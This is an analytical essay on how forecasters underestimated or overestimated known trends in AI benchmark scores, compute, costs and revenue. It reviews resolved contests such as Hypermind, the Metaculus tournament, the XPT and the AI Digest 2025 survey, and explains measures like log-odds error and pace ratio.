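# Underestimating the Size of Known Trends in AI Capability Forecasting

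## What it means to underestimate a known trend, and how to measure it

AI capability forecasting means predicting, with numbers and dates, what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do. Some forecasters predict scores on standard tests. Others predict how much computing power the largest training run will use, the length of the tasks a model can finish on its own, or the year a machine will reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The forecasters include machine learning researchers, professionals who work for prize money, and amateurs on public websites. Enough of their target dates have now passed to compare the predictions with what happened.

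Much of that record concerns trends that were already visible. Scores and computing budgets were rising, and forecasters expected both to keep rising, but their forecasts were often too low. In August 2021, a crowd of paid forecasters expected the best score on a difficult mathematics test to nearly double by the following June. It rose more than sevenfold. When a forecaster gets the direction of change right but the rate wrong, the gap between forecast and outcome is a *magnitude error*.

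### Benchmarks, questions and resolution

Most forecasts that can be checked are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. A program can therefore mark a model's attempts and report the share it got right. MATH, from 2021, has about 12,000 problems from school mathematics competitions, and the model has to write out its answer. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, at levels from high school to professional exams.

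The MATH and MMLU benchmarks both looked hard when they came out, as Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper recalled in 2023 in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The computer science students who tried MATH got between 40% and 90% right, while the best model got about 7%. On MMLU, most models did little better than guessing (25%), though OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 44%.

A forecasting question asks for a number as of a given date, such as the highest MATH score that anyone will have reported by June 30, 2022. Forecasters usually answer with a probability distribution. The median is the value they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. A 90% interval runs from their 5th percentile to their 95th, and they expect the true value to fall inside it nine times in ten. The question *resolves* when the organiser determines the answer using the question's stated rules.

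Those rules shape what people are forecasting. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* ("SOTA" is state of the art, the best result so far) counts the highest score reported by June 30 of each year. The model must not have been specially trained on MMLU's own data. Its makers don't have to release it, but they must have announced the score in a paper or through an official company channel. A forecaster therefore has to guess both how good the models will be and when somebody will publish the scores.

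### Four outcomes

Once a question has resolved, a forecast about a trend belongs to one of four groups. The forecaster either missed the trend, expecting no real change or change in the opposite direction, or saw the trend and underestimated its size, got it about right, or overestimated it. As an example of the first group, at least one person told MATH's creators soon after the dataset appeared that it was pointless because it was too far beyond what models could do.

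The same forecasters can underestimate progress on one benchmark and overestimate it on another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks back at a survey of 421 forecasters. Their forecast for the year's best score on Cybench, a test of computer security skills, was about 20 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software, they expected a best score of 88%, but the actual best was 81%.

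One workable convention is to count a forecast as about right if the outcome fell between the forecaster's own 25th and 75th percentiles. If only a median survives, the forecast could count as about right if, for example, the actual rise was within 25% of the forecast rise. Both cutoffs are arbitrary, but the cutoff should be set before looking at the results, or people will choose one that flatters them.

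### The measures

The plainest measure is the signed error:

signed error = outcome − forecast

A positive number means that the forecaster underestimated progress. For test scores, the difference is in percentage points, but a ten-point gain doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Going from 45% to 55% is a modest improvement, while going from 89% to 99% eliminates ten of every eleven mistakes. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so a forecast of 52% can be at most 48 points too low, however fast AI improves.

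Log-odds deal with both problems. For a score *p* written as a fraction,

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

log-odds error = log-odds(outcome) − log-odds(forecast)

In log-odds, a score of 50% is zero. Each doubling of a score near 0% adds about 0.69, and so does each halving of the error rate near 100%. The scale assumes a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, but guessing raises the floor on a multiple-choice test, and errors in the answer key lower the ceiling on almost any test. This matters most near the top, where going from 98% to 99% adds as much in log-odds as going from 50% to 67% but may be little more than noise. By then the benchmark has reached *saturation*, the stage at which scores no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones.

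Computing power, spending and task length have no ceiling, and for them the natural comparison is a ratio:

growth error = ln(outcome / forecast)

Suppose a forecaster expected 100 units and the outcome was 400. The log error is ln 4, about 1.39, and dividing it by ln 2 gives 2, so the forecast was two doublings too low. A forecaster who expected 10 and saw 40 was also two doublings too low, though the signed error is 30 instead of 300. This measure doesn't account for time, so missing two doublings is a small error in the growth rate over a decade but a large one over a year.

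The *pace ratio* brings time in. It is the actual rate of change divided by the forecast rate, and over a shared period it comes to

pace ratio = (outcome − start) / (forecast − start)

with all three values on the same scale, whether points, log-odds or logarithms. If the quantity above stood at 50 when the forecaster wrote down 100, the forecast was for one doubling, the world delivered three, and the ratio is 3. Above 1 means faster than forecast. The weak spot is the starting value, which people often record carelessly. When the forecast sits close to the start, the denominator is tiny and the ratio can become enormous over a trivial miss.

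Planners may care more about *months early or late*, the gap between the date a level was reached and the date it was forecast to be reached. For a quantity that grows exponentially, this gap is the number of doublings by which the forecast fell short, multiplied by the forecast doubling time. For test scores, measuring the gap requires forecasts for several dates, to find when the forecast curve reaches the actual score. Where that curve is nearly flat, a difference of a point or two can mean a gap of years.

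The measures so far use only the median, but two others use the whole distribution. One is the probability that the forecaster assigned to what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters (generalists chosen for a strong record in earlier tournaments) in a 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% probability to the gold-level Olympiad result that AI systems achieved in July 2025. Such a low probability is a good measure of surprise, but on its own it doesn't show whether the forecaster expected too much progress or too little, and events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen.

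The other measure is interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecaster's intervals. Good 90% intervals should contain about 90% of outcomes. But a forecaster can get perfect coverage by giving uselessly wide intervals, and a narrow miss counts the same as a large one.

### The contest of 2021

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley whose group had helped create MATH and MMLU, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks as of June 30 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, a video recognition test called Something Something v2, and adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures how well a model recognises small pictures that have been altered to fool it. Two other questions were about computing power.

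When the forecasts were made, the record on MATH was 6.9%. The crowd's median forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt thought the crowd was bold, and wrote at the time that he wasn't sure the top of his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. The actual record on June 30, 2022 was 50.3%.

The signed error is 50.3 − 12.7 = 37.6 points. In log-odds, the start is ln(0.069/0.931) = −2.60, the forecast is −1.93 and the result is 0.01. The crowd expected a rise of 0.67 and the actual rise was 2.61, so the pace ratio is about 3.9. In percentage points, the ratio is 43.4 to 5.8, or 7.5. Both figures are correct, so anyone who quotes a pace ratio for a test score should say which scale it uses. Log-odds is more sensible here because going from 7% to 13% is a bigger achievement than gaining six points in the middle of the range.

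The underestimate was milder on MMLU. The record rose from 44% to 67.5%, while the crowd expected it to reach 57.1%. In log-odds, the actual rise was 0.97 and the forecast rise was 0.53, a ratio of about 1.8. Rescaling the scores so that random guessing counts as zero lowers the ratio only to 1.7.

The starting value makes far more difference. The MMLU leaderboard reprinted in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) has three candidates for the 2021 record: 43.9% for GPT-3 given a few examples, 48.9% for UnifiedQA, and 53.9% for GPT-3 with extra training. The pace ratio is 2.3 if the starting value is 48.9%, but 4.4 if it is 53.9%, which is worse than the ratio for MATH. The signed error is 10.4 points in every case, so it is the safer figure to use for MMLU.

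| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Signed error (points) | Log-odds error | Inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 | no |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 | no |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 | yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 | yes |

The crowd was too optimistic about adversarial CIFAR-10, by 3.8 points. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because resistance to tampering is a safety property, while the other three benchmarks measure raw ability. The worry may be justified, but a gap of that size on one benchmark, within the crowd's own interval, is weak evidence for it.

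Two of the four outcomes fell inside their forecast intervals. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the outcomes independent, two or more misses would occur about 5% of the time. The outcomes weren't independent, because MATH and MMLU both depend on progress in language models, so the evidence of overconfidence is weaker than the 5% figure would imply.

The contest also may not have drawn out the best forecasts available. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes over four years, which Steinhardt estimated at about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. One entrant who had complained about the limit later guessed that, without it, there was about a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

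Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score, with no limits on the shape of the distribution. The June 2022 score was already at roughly the 75th percentile of that forecast, which low pay and clumsy software can't explain.

### A record on the last day

Google's Minerva model set the MATH record, which Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced in *Minerva* on June 30, 2022, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence.

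If Google had waited one more day, until July 1, to announce its result, the question would presumably have resolved at 6.9%. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the announcement, gives that figure as the best previously published score on MATH, unchanged since the contest opened. The signed error would have been −5.8 points, and the crowd's forecast would have been recorded as too optimistic.

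The size of the one-year error was partly luck, but it seems better explained by the published record, which was a poor measure of model ability that spring. Lewkowycz and colleagues also ran MATH on davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public model, and it scored 19.1%. Nobody had published a full result for it. With 19.1% as the outcome, the pace ratio is 1.7, so the forecast was still an underestimate. That score is also close to the 20% that, by Planned Obsolescence's account, the crowd had thought models were extremely unlikely to pass.

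The same results show roughly how much each step contributed to the jump. PaLM, the general model on which Google built Minerva, scored 8.8%. Further training on technical web pages and scientific papers raised the score to 33.6%. The researchers then had the model answer each problem 64 times and kept the most common answer, which raised it to 50.3%. A forecaster who expected the extra training but overlooked the voting would still have predicted much too low a score, and a line through past scores shows neither step.

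Measuring the error in months removes most of the luck of when a result is published. The crowd's medians for the four years were 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%. A straight line between the last two reaches 50.3% around the end of May 2025, so that score arrived about 35 months early. If Google had published a day later, the gap would have been only one day shorter. The delay could have moved the miss from the 2022 question to the 2023 one, but the score would still have been far above the crowd's median of 21%.

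### The later resolutions

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reported that the records in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Even these figures depended on the rules for which results counted. The MATH figure came from a paper that gave a version of GPT-4 extra training. The same paper also used a better method of choosing among answers, which added about ten points, but Steinhardt excluded that result because the researchers had trained the method on data that the rules did not allow.

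The nearest settled figure for the end of the contest comes from a different question. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus forecasters to predict the record at the start of 2025, and the question resolved at 94.8%. Since a record can't fall, 94.8% is a lower bound for June 2025, provided that the contest's rules and the question's rules would have admitted the same models.

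| MATH, forecasts of 2021 | Forecast | Result | Signed error (points) | Log-odds error | Pace ratio since 2021 (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 | 3.9 |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | +48.6 | +2.15 | 2.7 |
| June 2025 | 52% | 94.8% or more | +42.8 or more | +2.8 or more | 2.0 or more |

Whether the original forecasts got better or worse with time depends on the measure. The error in points grew until the ceiling on scores limited it, and the error in log-odds kept growing, but the pace ratio nearly halved. These results are consistent because most of the error arose in the first year. After June 2022, the crowd's 2021 curve was still too shallow, but by much less. Actual progress ran at about 1.4 times the forecast pace in the second year and about 1.5 times over the two years after that. The crowd therefore made a large mistake about a sudden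 jump and a moderate one about the slope. Projecting a single pace ratio of 3.9 forward as a correction would have overshot badly.

The forecasters could also revise their numbers each year, and those revisions are a fairer test of whether they learned. In July 2022, after the first results were known, Hypermind's median forecasts for June 2023 were 64.1% on MATH and 72.5% on MMLU. The miss on MATH shrank to 5.5 points, with a pace ratio of 1.4. The miss on MMLU grew from 10.4 points to 13.9, with a pace ratio of 4.7, and the result again fell far outside the crowd's distribution.

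The second MMLU miss is hard to excuse. Minerva was much better than the record holder, DeepMind's Chinchilla, on the science and mathematics third of the test. Steinhardt (2022) calculated that a model combining the strengths of these two existing models would score 74.2%. Hypermind's median forecast for a year ahead was lower than that, and Steinhardt said at the time that it was too low. One participant later wondered whether the median still included old forecasts that nobody had updated. If it did, some of the error came from how Hypermind combined forecasts rather than from anyone's judgement.

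Other forecasters did well on the same questions in the same month. Steinhardt's medians were 73% for MATH, 3.4 points too high, and 82% for MMLU, 4.4 points too low. The results fell at his 41st and 66th percentiles, respectively. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Two questions are a very small sample, and Steinhardt had just learned first-hand from what happened in 2022. Still, he estimated the size of the trend about right, though it was no easier for him to see than for the Hypermind crowd.

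To assess any resolved forecast, an analyst notes the record on the day of the forecast and its source, the median, and the result, then calculates the signed error and the pace ratio. The analyst repeats the calculation with the deadline a month earlier, with the deadline a month later, and with the next most defensible starting record. If the forecast stays in the same one of the four groups each time, the label is reliable. If it switches groups when the deadline moves, as the MATH forecast for 2022 does, the analyst uses the number of months early or late instead. If it switches groups when the starting record changes, the analyst reports only the signed error and omits the pace ratio.

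## What resolved forecasting contests show

Four benchmarks are too few to show whether forecasters usually underestimate AI progress or did so only in one contest. Three larger exercises provide more evidence: a Metaculus tournament funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 exercise with superforecasters and domain experts, and a survey that the website AI Digest ran among its readers at the end of 2024. In all three, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores more often than they overestimated them. They also overestimated progress on other measures, in one case by a factor of more than thirty.

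### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament in 2019. Its 111 questions had horizons of six months to more than six years, and the best forecasters won money. By June 2023, 69 questions had resolved unambiguously. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) compared the outcomes with the site's combined forecast at the moment each question closed.

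The questions fell into four groups. The first was about the best scores on machine learning benchmarks. The second was about computing hardware, such as the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. The third was about how many papers researchers would post in some subfield by a given date. The fourth was about economic measures, including the market value of technology companies.

For each question, Prieto worked out where the true value fell in the forecast distribution. Outcomes should be spread evenly between the 0th and 100th percentiles if forecasts are unbiased, and should bunch near the top if forecasters habitually expect too little progress. Across all 69 questions, a standard statistical test detected no departure from an even spread.

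Two opposite errors cancelled out in that result. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both computing hardware and the number of papers, and the difference between these errors was too large to put down to chance. They also slightly overestimated the economic figures, but chance could explain that error.

Percentiles show the direction of an error but not its size. An outcome at the 95th percentile could be two points above a narrow forecast or thirty points above a wide one. Prieto's analysis is therefore good evidence that forecasters tended to underestimate benchmark scores, but it doesn't provide a pace ratio for correcting forecasts.

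The overestimates also don't necessarily mean that forecasters misjudged how fast AI was improving. As Prieto pointed out, most of the 500 fastest supercomputers run numerical simulations, and some of the top ones have no graphics processors, the chips that AI training depends on. Paper counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing.

The forecasts as a whole were not very good. Metaculus scored them on a logarithmic scale, on which a forecaster gets zero for spreading probability evenly over the question's range. The tournament average was 0.701, against 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on the site, and about 30% of the forecasts did no better than an even spread. Prieto suggested that the questions might be harder than usual, or that they attracted less effort despite the prizes. The comparison is imperfect, because an even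 spread is easier to beat when a question's range is very wide. But in an earlier Metaculus series on AI, from 2019 and 2020, a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766 and showed no sign of bias. Only 11 of those questions were of the same type, so the gap may not mean much.

Bad luck with dates doesn't seem to explain the worst misses, since Prieto found none that resembled Minerva's last-day record. When forecasters were too optimistic, they were usually far too optimistic. The true value fell below their 10th percentile more often than it fell between their 10th and 50th. If the forecasts were well calibrated, four times as many outcomes would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

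Most of these questions resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the tournament is mainly a record of how people forecast AI when the field got much less attention and money.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The second contest, usually called the XPT, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four stages of forecasting and debate. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded both accuracy and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

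By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Three were about 2024 scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU, and QuALITY, the last of which tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text. A fourth was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute published the probability that each group had given to what happened.

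| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the chance the group gave to a result at least that good, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many questions. On four independent questions, it would average as low as the experts did about 4% of the time, and as low as the superforecasters did about 0.1% of the time. Like the Hypermind benchmarks, these four questions weren't independent, so both averages are weaker evidence of miscalibration than those percentages imply. The superforecasters still look clearly too pessimistic. The evidence against the experts is weaker, and their QuALITY forecast was hardly a mistake, since they gave the outcome a 43.5% chance.

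The experts' forecast on MATH allows the most precise estimate of the miss. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, their final median for 2024 was 80%. Metaculus put the record at the start of 2025 at 94.8%. If the XPT admitted the same models, its outcome was no higher than that, and the experts were too low by at most 14.8 points. The record was 50.3% when they made their forecasts, so on the same assumption their pace ratio in log-odds was at most 2.1, compared with 3.9 for the Hypermind crowd's first year.

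The superforecasters' initial forecasts were much lower. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. Minerva had already reached 50.3%, so this implied only a 5% chance of gaining more than about five points in two years. The record passed 55% within a year. Steinhardt's explanation is that the superforecasters hadn't taken account of Minerva, which Google announced close to the first-stage deadline. He thought the experts might simply have heard about it in time.

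The superforecasters raised their forecasts a great deal in the later stages, but not by enough. One participant cited the result of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". In August 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave about even odds that the 2024 record on MMLU would beat the superforecasters' final 95th percentile. The Metaculus median was 90.2%, so that percentile must have been about 90%, less than four points above the 86.4% that GPT-4 had already scored.

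Forecasters underestimated training costs as well as test scores. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives median forecasts for the cost of the most expensive training run in 2024 of $35 million from superforecasters and $60 million from experts. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost had already reached $60 million in 2023. On Metaculus, however, forecasters had overestimated the power of the world's supercomputers. Forecasting that is very different from forecasting the budget of one AI company's largest project, so "compute" is too broad a category for a single rule about whether people guess too high or too low.

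#### Simple rules and group medians

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The typical participant failed to beat either of two mechanical rules, predicting no change or continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

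That result is weaker evidence for replacing forecasters with simple extrapolation than it seems, because it mostly reflects the organisers' choice of questions. Many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly, and a no-change forecast does well on both.

A no-change forecast of the MATH record for 2024, made in mid-2022, would have been at least 19.3 points too low, because the record rose by that much within a year. The experts missed by at most 14.8 points. A crude version of the trend rule would have put the record at 99.5%, by extending the log-odds pace of the year to June 2022 for two more years. That forecast would have been further off in log-odds than the experts' was. The average result over 38 questions is therefore weak evidence about which method to use for a benchmark that has just jumped.

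#### Too much optimism about climate technology

Forecasters in the same tournament also made large errors in the other direction. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, which were too high by factors of 32 and 60, or about five and six doublings.

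A general reluctance to forecast fast growth can't explain both the AI results and the climate technology results. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields. They were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. Their greater accuracy on the four AI questions may therefore partly reflect specialists' optimism about their own fields, and not only their knowledge. A forecaster who trusted the more bullish group because of the AI results would have done worse on carbon capture.

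### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest ran its survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. The 421 respondents came mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had worked on or studied AI, most of them for five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The respondents already believed in rapid progress, so a good result for them doesn't show that other groups would have done as well.

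Five of the questions each asked for the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025. Two of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, came up earlier. RE-Bench, created by the evaluator METR, has seven open-ended machine learning engineering problems, on which the supplied code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. OSWorld consists of everyday tasks on a desktop computer, and FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems. The pace ratios below use log-odds, except for RE-Bench, whose scores aren't percentages.

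| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | 0.7 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | 1.4 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 | 1.9 |

This is a much better record than Hypermind's. About a third of the respondents also gave 80% intervals, which contained the outcome about 81% of the time across the five benchmarks, almost perfect calibration. In several cases, though, the starting value or the outcome in the table is debatable.

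The overall median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was very close to the eventual result, but only because it combined two groups that had erred in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported scores that raised the record from 2% to about 24%. The median among those who had already answered was about 30 points too low, and *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) notes that o3 had passed that median before 2025 began. The median among those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high.

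The later group had just seen a score rise twelvefold in a month, and they wrongly expected more of the same. Epoch AI's analyst later admitted to the same mistake, having expected in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by December. A smaller problem with the measurement was that OpenAI had reported the starting score, while Epoch AI measured the final one. But when Epoch AI tested o3 itself, the best score it got was 18.7%.

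The final RE-Bench score of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Some other strong models, such as GPT-5.2, had no results, so the true best score may have been higher and the forecast somewhat too low.

A correction to the OSWorld result changed whether the forecast counts as an underestimate. Epoch AI first put the outcome at 66.3%, a pace ratio of 1.2, and later revised it to 72.6%, a ratio of 1.4. With a 25% cutoff for counting a forecast as about right, the forecast was about right under the first figure but an underestimate under the second. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, so the scores at the start and end of the year came from somewhat different tests.

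Respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified partly because they expected scores to climb quickly to saturation, as benchmark scores usually do once they take off. Many also started from 71.7%, the score OpenAI had reported for o3. Binksmith and colleagues did not accept that score because o3 had five attempts at each problem and the survey allowed one. The best eligible score that December was 62%, so forecasters who started from 71.7% were adding a year of progress to a number that was already about ten points too high. All the models Epoch AI has ever run on the benchmark have together solved 87% of its problems, and a single model would have needed to beat that combined total to reach the median forecast.

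Cybench had the opposite fault. The organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had expected the same improvement in log-odds from the correct starting point, they would have forecast 71% instead of 62%, and their error would have been 11 points instead of 20. The outdated baseline may therefore account for nearly half of the largest benchmark miss in the survey. Some respondents also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny, but the companies published them.

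Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the five benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected such machines later, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

#### The revenue miss

The respondents' worst underestimate was of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve). The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion, nearly twice as much. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome.

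One explanation Epoch AI considered is that some people may have forecast total revenue for the year, which would be lower than the annualised figure in December. But of the 33 respondents who explained their reasoning, nine clearly had annualised revenue in mind and only two clearly meant the full year. The rest were too vague to tell.

An outdated baseline is a more plausible explanation. The organisers gave a starting total of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI figure in it dated from August 2024. By December, the true total was about $6.4 billion. The $16 billion forecast was 3.4 times the organisers' total, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of $21.8 billion. By this estimate, the old baseline explains about half of the miss in logarithmic terms, and too low a growth rate explains the rest.

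That may be too generous to the respondents, because the survey materials gave the August date and people could have allowed for the extra months. Many wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Starting from $4.7 billion, those rates give $9.4 billion to $14.1 billion, which is below the median forecast. Starting from $6.4 billion, they give $12.8 billion to $19.2 billion, and the median falls in the middle of that range. Respondents seem to have started from roughly the right figure, in which case the whole error was in the growth rate. They expected revenue to double about every nine months, and it doubled about every five.

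Respondents may also have anchored on OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, which Binksmith and colleagues had given them. Adding Anthropic and xAI at triple their 2024 revenue brings the total to about $15 billion, very near the median forecast, though this is only a guess at how respondents reasoned.

The same people overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, up from under 0.5%, but the figure reached about 0.6%. Scaling up all their forecasts would have improved their revenue forecast but made this one less accurate.

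Respondents also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% to a rise in the rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI recorded all three as having happened, though the weapons question required some discretion. In May 2025, after OpenAI had rewritten its framework, Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare that question ambiguous. Three resolved questions, one of them in doubt, don't show much about bias.

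### How the questions and rules tilt the result

The errors on benchmarks were smaller in 2025 than in 2021. Some forecasters have probably learned, but the contests also differed in who took part, which tests they used and how far ahead people had to look. The 2025 survey covered a single year and drew people who expected fast progress, while in the XPT a mixed group forecast two or more years ahead. No one has given the same people comparable questions over the whole period, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from learning and how much from a change in participants.

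The choice of questions also affects how often forecasters seem to underestimate progress. Organisers usually pick benchmarks where scores are low and companies are competing to raise them. A record of 2% can't fall but could rise by 98 points, so the largest possible surprises are all on the upside. The misses on MATH and Cybench were still real errors, since forecasters knew the scores were low and could have allowed for it. But a count of underestimates across popular benchmarks exaggerates how often people would underestimate progress on a random selection of AI tasks. The pooled Metaculus result also depended on the mix of questions. With more questions about benchmarks and fewer about hardware and papers, the same forecasters would have looked too pessimistic overall.

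When a question resolves on the best reported score, forecasters who predict how well a good model will do, forgetting that they are forecasting the maximum, will also come out too low, even if they are right about progress. The best of many attempts tends to be well above a typical one. If ten companies have models that are equally good on average, but differences in training and testing make their scores vary by a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will on average be about 7.7 points above the mean. This mostly raises the level of the record scores and not the slope, so continuing the trend in records already allows for it if the starting score was also the best of ten.

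The same rule can also hide progress, as it did on MATH before Minerva. A forecast's accuracy also depends on which methods the rules exclude. In August 2023, a reader of *AI forecasting two years in* pointed to a paper in which GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH by writing and running code. The record two months earlier, without such tools, was 69.6%. Another reader replied that the benchmark's rules prohibited calculators, while a third wanted tools to count. A forecast of 77% would have been about seven points too low if tools counted and about seven points too high if they didn't.

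The next evidence of this kind will come from the AI Digest's 2026 survey. Forecasters had until January 25, 2026 to predict benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and how much AI adds to what people can do, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The forecasts cover the full year, so final results won't be available until it ends. The survey will be the first chance to see whether respondents who knew about the 2025 revenue miss raised their forecasts of revenue growth, and whether they raised them too far.

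Anyone judging a current forecast can run the baseline check that would have caught the Cybench problem. They can start by finding the best existing score that meets the question's rules, looking beyond the leaderboard to companies' technical reports and government evaluations. They can then work out how much improvement the forecaster expected, in log-odds for test scores or as a growth factor for money and computing power, and apply it to the corrected baseline. If this moves the forecast by more than a few points, they should fix the baseline before making any allowance for underestimation, because otherwise the allowance will count the same error twice.

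## What expert panels and surveys expected, and what happened

Governments and companies are more likely to consult experts than participants in forecasting contests, although most experts have no forecasting record. Two long-running projects collect experts' numerical forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked the same group new questions roughly every month since June 2025. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, mainly about when machines will reach particular milestones.

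AI has already passed several levels that these experts didn't expect until 2030 or later, and the largest misses are in mathematics. Most of the questions won't resolve for years, so the experts' average error is not yet known.

### How LEAP works

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) survey 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. They invited the kind of people policymakers would consult, such as highly cited authors and contributors to leading models. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

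Experts who accept an invitation to take part in a survey may differ from those who ignore it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. On LEAP, 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitation list, the results hardly changed.

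For most questions with a numerical answer, panellists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for one or more future dates. They see the rules for resolving the question and, where one exists, a past value to start from. Unlike respondents to the AI Impacts surveys, they earn more for accurate forecasts. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. In the results, "the median expert" means the median of the experts' 50th-percentile forecasts.

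### Scores that arrived years early

LiveCodeBench Pro is a regularly updated set of difficult programming problems. LEAP asked about the Hard section between November 20 and December 20, 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Scores on later problem sets may be lower, but the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more.

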